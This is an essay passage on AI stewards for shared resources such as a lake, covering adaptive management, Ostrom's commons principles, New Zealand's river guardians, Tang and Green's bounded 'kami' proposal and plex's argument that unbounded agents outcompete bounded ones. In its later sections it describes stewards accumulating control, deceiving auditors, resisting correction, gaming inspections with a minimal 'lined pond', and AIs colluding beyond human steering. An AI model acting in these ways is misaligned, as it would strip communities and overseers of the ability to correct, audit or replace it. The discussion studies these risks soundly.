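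Small changes are the safest to try, but their effects can take a very long time to detect. Suppose the clarity of the lake varies from year to year with a standard deviation of half a metre. If a large cut in fertiliser improved clarity by half a metre, comparing the eight years before the cut with the eight years after would show the improvement fairly well. If a small cut improved it by 10 centimetres, the same comparison would need about 200 years before the cut and 200 after. Comparing 25 lakes with the cut to 25 without it would reduce the wait to eight years, as long as the lakes were similar enough. AI stewards could make such joint trials much easier to run.

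A manager who can stop a trial may still be unable to reverse its effects, since any phosphorus added to a lake stays there. It is safer to experiment by reducing pressure on a system than by increasing it, and to stay where the system could recover from the worst plausible result. Running a trial in one bay of a lake limits the damage only if a collapse there wouldn't spread.

Duck hunting in the United States is one of the better examples. Since 1995, the federal wildlife agency has set the yearly rules for mallards using several competing models of the population. After each count, it gives more weight to the models that predicted it well. If two models start with equal weight, and one gave the observed count a probability of 30% and the other 10%, their weights become 75% and 25%. The agency doesn't have to decide in advance which model is right, and it learns from ordinary hunting seasons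 without risking the birds.

Such successes are unusual. In 2007 the ecologist Carl Walters, who helped develop adaptive management, looked back on more than 100 attempts to use it. He counted most as failures because nobody ever carried out an experiment, and the few that went ahead had serious problems with monitoring. Walters blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision-makers who wouldn't admit to uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of organising the experiments.

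AI could reduce the cost of monitoring and do much of the organising. It is less likely to help an official who doesn't want to tell farmers that their losses are part of an experiment. An AI in charge would face the same problem, since the farmers would still have to put up with the experiment.

### People who respond to the steward

Farmers, unlike water plants, can change their behaviour in response to the steward's plans. Suppose accurate records show that 30% of the phosphorus entering the lake comes from fertiliser spread in March. A steward that bans spreading in March might expect the phosphorus to fall by 30%, but the records only show what farmers did without a ban. If most farmers spread the same fertiliser in February or April instead, it might fall by only 5%.

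In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model can predict the effect of a new economic policy only if it includes how people will respond to that policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Past data had suggested that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once people came to expect the inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the relationship no longer held.

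Several of the results about models don't account for changes in how a system behaves. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment's rules never change. Conant and Ashby assume that each state of the system occurs with a fixed frequency. They say that if the frequencies drift slowly, the regulator's model has to change with them, but people may respond to a new rule overnight.

A steward needs to include itself in its model of the system. Virgo and colleagues' framework allows for this by defining which combined states of the regulator and its environment are acceptable. For a lake, those states might include how much residents trust the steward and whether they still monitor the water themselves.

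The steward's warnings also affect the data it learns from. Suppose it forecasts that the lake will turn murky, the farmers cut back, and the lake stays clear. If the steward learns from that record without accounting for the farmers' response, it will count the warning as a false alarm. It may then give a weaker warning the next time the lake is at risk.

More capable AI could predict many of these responses, perhaps by studying how farmers reacted to earlier rules or by asking them. It could then sometimes make a forecast that stays accurate after people hear it and react. For example, if the chance of a murky lake is 80% minus whatever chance the steward announces, announcing 40% makes the true chance 40%.

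Sometimes no such forecast exists. Suppose all the farmers cut back if the steward announces a chance of 50% or more, and none do otherwise. The true chance is 20% if they cut back and 80% if they don't. Announcing 50% or more therefore makes the true chance 20%, and announcing less makes it 80%, so every forecast is wrong. A more capable AI would have the same problem. The steward could keep its forecast secret, but then the farmers couldn't check the reasons for its decisions.

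## Who sets the limits, and whether many local stewards can last

Farmers who can't check a steward's reasons have little cause to accept its limits, especially if other people chose those limits. People who use the same lake often want different things from it, and measurements can't settle who is right. Swimmers might want to see 3 metres down. Farmers upstream might accept 2 metres if they could keep spreading manure, and some anglers prefer greener water because it feeds more fish.

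### Limits are choices

A steward that sets limits from past data can still take sides, because the limits depend on which years it counts. Suppose people could see 4 metres down into the water for sixty years, but only 2 metres in the forty years since farmers began using fertiliser. The average is 3.2 metres over the whole century and 2 metres over the last forty years. A steward that uses the shorter record sides with the farmers, even if nobody meant it to.

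If people are asked to choose the limit, someone still has to decide who counts as a user of the lake, and that decision can determine the result. Suppose 60 households on the shore want 3 metres and 90 households in the farming valley want 2. A survey of the shore would give 3 metres, and a survey of the whole catchment would give 2.

At Chilika Lake in India, newcomers began to compete with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and four community members were shot in the violence that followed in 1999. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) uses the lake as an example of what can happen when people have no cheap and accessible way to settle a dispute.

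### Rules that communities made for themselves

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it unless the state controls it or someone owns it privately. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had managed a forest, fishery or irrigation system themselves, sometimes for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight design principles that the lasting arrangements seemed to share.

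Cox and colleagues tested the principles on 77 cases from later research. They split three of the principles in two, which gives eleven conditions. The table shows how many cases succeeded where each condition held and where it didn't. (The totals vary because many cases lacked information about some conditions.)

| Condition | Successes where it held | Successes where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
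| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to each user's contribution | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| The monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that start small and increase | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
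| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Several levels of organisation, from local upwards | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The row about accountable monitors matters most for an AI steward, since watching the system would be a large part of its job. At Jylachitti, a forest in Nepal, households paid for two guards and supervised them. At Dhulikhel, another Nepalese forest, the local authorities paid the guards and users had no say over them. By the end of the study, people there were starting to take too much timber. The municipality had also banned all harvesting, including the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always collected. Few people obeyed, so the ban probably protected the forest less than a looser limit would have.

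Some communities also agree in advance on how to share a resource when it runs short. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers normally receive water according to the needs of their fields, but in a drought every household gets a subsistence minimum. The people who set a steward's limits could write a similar rule for bad years, instead of leaving the steward to decide which limit to break first.

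The table shows associations, and causation can run in the other direction. In a study of 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Cox and colleagues also relied on each author's judgement of what counted as success.

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) re-examined 69 of these cases with a stricter test, counting a case as a success only if the resource hadn't deteriorated and the users had no serious problems with conflict or trust. The successful cases met 8.7 of the eleven conditions on average and the others 4.3. Any one condition was a weak predictor of success by itself, so a designer can't expect much from adopting only the easiest. The useful combination also depended on the resource. Rules about who may fish mattered more for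 fish that travel long distances, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for resources that stay in place, such as trees. Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information, so the exact combinations are uncertain.

Most of the criticism that Cox and colleagues found was theoretical. Some critics consider clear boundaries too rigid, since herders in the Sahel negotiate access to overlapping pastures as conditions change. Others worry that a few powerful people can run what is formally a village assembly. Chawla, Morrison and Cumming (2024) conclude in *Actor Resistance Influences Effectiveness of Ostrom's Design Principles for Governing Contested Landscapes* that anyone applying the principles to complex landscapes, such as the edges of cities, must allow for how much users differ and how far they resist. A lake with swimmers, farmers and anglers is closer to such a landscape than a village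 whose members all irrigate from one canal.

### A river with legal guardians

New Zealand has tried giving a river its own representatives. Māori communities along the Whanganui River had pursued claims over it for more than a century when parliament passed the Te Awa Tupua Act in 2017. The Act recognises the river, from the mountains to the sea, as a living whole called Te Awa Tupua. It also makes the river a legal person, so it can own property, sue and be held liable, much as a company can.

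Two guardians act in the river's name. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. They must speak for the river, protect its health and well-being, and act as landowner for the parts of the riverbed that used to belong to the state. A larger group, which includes iwi, councils, environmentalists, and commercial and recreational users, must write a strategy for the river. The settlement also provided a NZ$30 million fund to support the river's health.

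The guardians' powers are narrower than the phrase "legal person" suggests. The Act creates no ownership of the water and leaves private property and existing permits in place, so a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the headwaters. Councils still decide who may take water or discharge waste, but they must take account of the river's status and of four values listed in the Act, including that the people and the river are inseparable. The guardians can argue, negotiate and go to court, but they have no general veto.

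The Act's clearest results so far are in who takes part in decisions. For example, when partners set out to rebuild the port at the river's mouth, they based the project on the four values, and local Māori groups helped to lead it. There is little evidence yet that the Act has made the water cleaner. Any improvement would be hard to show, because much of the river's mud comes from steep, eroding farmland and will keep coming for decades.

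Setting limits is still political under the Act, because its four values include no figure for mud or flow and people have to negotiate one. But the Act separates speaking for a river from controlling it, and an AI could do the first without the second. It could monitor the water, predict the effect of each permit and draft objections. Human guardians would decide which objections to make and take responsibility for them.

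### Many small stewards with an end date

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI propose a more ambitious plan in *6-Pack of Care* (2025). They borrow the word "kami" from Shinto, the Japanese religion in which a river or a grove can have its own spirit. Their kami is an AI steward that looks after one place or community and has no goals beyond it. If the community disperses or no longer needs the kami, people can switch it off "with no regret". A region would have many kami instead of one system in charge of everything.

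*Civic AI*, a project of the Institute for Ethics in AI, lists six principles that draw on the political theorist Joan Tronto's work on care. The first four form a cycle in which a system finds out what people need, makes specific promises, delivers on them competently, and changes when the people it serves object. The fifth, solidarity, includes making it easy to leave a provider that stops listening. The sixth, symbiosis, covers the kami and their limits.

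Citizens would set those limits together. *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* describes how Taiwan dealt with fraudulent investment adverts that used fake videos of well-known people. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages inviting the public to help set the agenda. Then 447 citizens, selected to match the population, met online in 44 groups of about ten, and AI tools transcribed and summarised their discussions. More than 85% of participants supported the final package, and the legislature acted on it within months. Tang (2026) reports that scam adverts impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

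That shows ordinary people can agree on enforceable rules quickly, though Tang gives no comparison that would separate the effect of the deliberation from that of the law. Scam adverts are also easier to agree about than a lake, because almost everyone except the scammers and some platforms gains from fewer of them, whereas cleaner water may cost particular farmers a large part of their income.

A kami would have caps on its resources, an expiry date, and a ban on widening its scope without new democratic approval. Tang and Green illustrate this with a hypothetical bot that helps people after a flood. Its licence lasts six weeks and covers only flood relief. It deletes personal data after 90 days unless people ask to transfer it, and it passes a cross-border housing case to a regional steward. When its licence expires, it gives its maps and records to the housing office and shuts down. Tang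 and Green suggest rehearsing such a handover twice a year.

A six-week term suits flood relief, but a lake needs care for decades. Tang and Green propose that the software expire and its duty pass to a successor. The community would then have regular chances to replace a steward without leaving the lake unattended. It would also need a way to check that the lake is still inside its viability kernel at each handover.

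The project lists "within-scope power-seeking" as a weakness in its own design. This is the problem of the agent that seeks ever more certainty, but within a smaller area. Tang and Green write that "boundedness is enforced, not inherent", so a kami that gains the means to break its caps is dangerous even while it keeps to its assigned task. For instance, a lake steward might come to control the only copy of the water records and every farm's drainage pumps. Each step could help the lake, but the council might end up unable to do without the steward.

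The proposed remedies are outside checks on the caps, independent audits of the kami's resources, and an oversight board that monitors what it can do. These would help against a steward whose growth leaves records, but less against one that could deceive its auditors. Civic AI also acknowledges that caps restrict a system only while it is running. If training has rewarded a system for resisting correction, the caps leave that tendency in place, so communities would need a say in the training too.

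### When each steward keeps its own limits

Several local stewards can each do their job well and together produce a bad result. Suppose three villages around the lake each have a kami that keeps the village's phosphorus to the agreed 10 tonnes a year. The lake then receives 30 tonnes a year, but it can absorb only 25.

Tang proposes two rules for such cases. Under federation, the kami agree on common procedures, much as countries sign treaties. Under subsidiarity, a wider steward steps in only when a more local one can't solve the problem. Here a steward for the whole lake would have to cut the villages' shares, and the old disagreement would return as an argument about whose share to cut. Tang and Green accept that the harder work is deciding who defines "local" and who may overrule a local steward. Federations may also perform poorly in practice, since a single coordinator usually did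 better than a team of separate agents in the tests reported in *Worse Together*.

At Hu's three-hour workshop in Chiang Mai, Thailand, in January 2026, fifteen participants explored what else could go wrong if every shared resource had a kami. They split into groups to design kami for family life, a knowledge archive and community resources, then spent twenty minutes attacking their designs. The results are speculative but useful as a list of problems to look for.

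Stewards can conflict because most people belong to several communities at once. A family's kami might want someone home for dinner while a neighbourhood's kami wants the same person at a meeting. At present that person decides. If the two kami negotiate instead, they could strike a bargain about the person without involving them. Hu thinks open disputes between kami are healthier than forced agreement, provided people can inspect the negotiations and are free to leave.

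Participants also noticed that a steward needs the same information to care for people as to spy on them. They imagined a family kami that detects a wife's low mood and advises her husband to buy flowers. The same kami could detect when either of them was lying. On farms around a lake, sensors that measure fertiliser could also reveal a farmer's working hours and finances. A steward could avoid some of this by measuring phosphorus where each stream enters the lake, but it would then have less information about where the phosphorus came from.

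The group working on community resources wanted its kami to make sure nobody went without basic needs, but found that the kami would first have to decide which needs are basic. People in different cultures answer that differently, so the limit was again political. Participants also disagreed about how to care for a system. Some compared good care to tending a Japanese garden, where the gardener shapes every tree, and others to leaving a cactus to grow on its own.

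It also matters who governs the steward. A kami designed by a company may serve the company, and one designed by a majority may neglect a minority. Hu suggests that the community should govern its kami as another shared resource, but whoever does the governing also needs watching, and so on. Ostrom's successful cases offer a partial solution, because the chain usually ended with the users, who could see what the monitors were doing and had a direct interest in the result. Users would find it harder to check a monitor that is an AI whose reasoning they can't follow.

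### Whether bounded agents would survive competition

All of this could fail if agents that accept limits lose out to agents that don't. An AI safety researcher known as plex put this objection to Tang, first in comments on Tang's post and then in a conversation published on SayIt, a transcript archive.

plex's argument has several steps. A capable agent that can modify itself or build successors tends towards pursuing long-range goals, unless some guarantee of boundedness carries over to every successor. Agents that seek power tend to end up with more of it. As AI systems improve one another, the gap between them and people grows until people can no longer steer them. Rules don't constrain them, because a strong enough agent finds the nearest action that the rules don't forbid. The AIs might also agree among themselves to merge their aims, with little reason to include people.

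Competition could undermine the purpose of a rule even if everyone obeys it. If every powerful AI had to maintain a human community, plex expects the winners to be those that used the fewest resources to do so. Tang compared this to keeping a garden of plastic plants. An AI required to maintain a lake might similarly keep a lined pond with just enough fish to pass inspection.

Tang concedes that "a maximizing agent beats satisficing agents by default", but argues that this default depends on how easy it is to attack. Ambitious agents win where attack is easier than defence, but where defence is easier, communities with bounded agents can protect themselves and one another, and cooperation becomes the better strategy. Tang therefore wants to build up defences first, in communities that already work well together, and spread the rules from there.

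A simple calculation illustrates what the two sides disagree about. Suppose communities with bounded stewards grow their resources by 5% a year, because they spend part of their income on care, while a few rivals with unbounded agents grow theirs by 10%. If the rivals start with 1% of all resources, they overtake the rest after about 99 years, or about ten years if everything happens ten times as fast. Now suppose inspectors catch one rival in ten each year and confiscate half of what it owns. The rivals then grow by only 4.5% a year on average, and their share shrinks. If the rivals hide better and inspectors catch only one in fifty, they grow by 8.9% a year on average and overtake the rest after about 126 years.

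In this model, the outcome depends on how much faster unbounded agents grow, how often inspectors catch them, and whether anyone can still punish them once they are large. plex is pessimistic about all three. plex argues that companies will profit more from less bounded AI, and that because boundedness is a matter of degree, a firm can make its AI slightly less bounded each year without an obvious violation. It is much easier for the firm to hide how far it has gone than for others to find out.

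Tang's main precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out Freon and similar gases that damage the ozone layer. plex answers that reasonably good substitutes existed and that giving up Freon was a small sacrifice compared with giving up powerful AI. Tang points out that the substitutes weren't ready at scale, and that the treaty's deadlines pushed companies to develop them. Tang seems to be right about the history, but an AI that exceeds its scope inside a private data centre leaves no trace like that of the gases, which collect in air that anyone can sample. Scientists noticed from such samples in 2018 that somebody was producing one of the gases again.

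Both sides rely on strong assumptions. plex has to assume that agents drift towards unbounded goals, which Thorstad and others dispute, and that they do so before anyone can build effective enforcement. One commenter on Tang's post doubts the speed, because constantly updating one enormous network may use so much energy that a collection of smaller, specialised systems gives better value. The market might then favour something like kami. Tang has to assume that defence can stay ahead as AI improves, that most of the largest developers will keep to the rules, and that individual kami will keep to their limits. Tang describes the six principles as a way to get loyal agents to cooperate and leaves the loyalty of each agent mainly to other research. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* likewise presents them as an addition to existing safety work. Since plex's first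 step concerns whether any one agent stays bounded, Tang's plan depends on that research succeeding.

Ostrom's cases partly support Tang, because they include many communities that restrained people who took too much. But no fisher or farmer in those cases could copy themselves or grow stronger than everyone else combined.

Researchers could get better evidence by letting bounded agents build their own successors in a simulation and checking whether the caps survive ten or a hundred generations. If the caps usually survived, plex's first step would look weaker. Auditors could try to detect agents that secretly exceed their caps, and repeat the test with each new model to see whether hiding or detection is getting easier. Prices would show how much more companies pay for agents with a broader scope. Tang mentions a simulator with a scenario in which one group tries to turn everything into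 paperclips and another defends against it. plex accepts that such experiments can provide useful data, but warns that a system in a toy world may behave differently from one that detects it could win in the real world.

Despite their disagreement, plex and Tang both want a stable arrangement at the top that prevents the worst outcomes and otherwise leaves people free. plex still expects this to require a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability, but considers Tang's work on helping people reason and coordinate one of the most useful approaches so far. Tang adds that well-coordinated communities would be able to stop if the next step in AI proved impossible to take safely.
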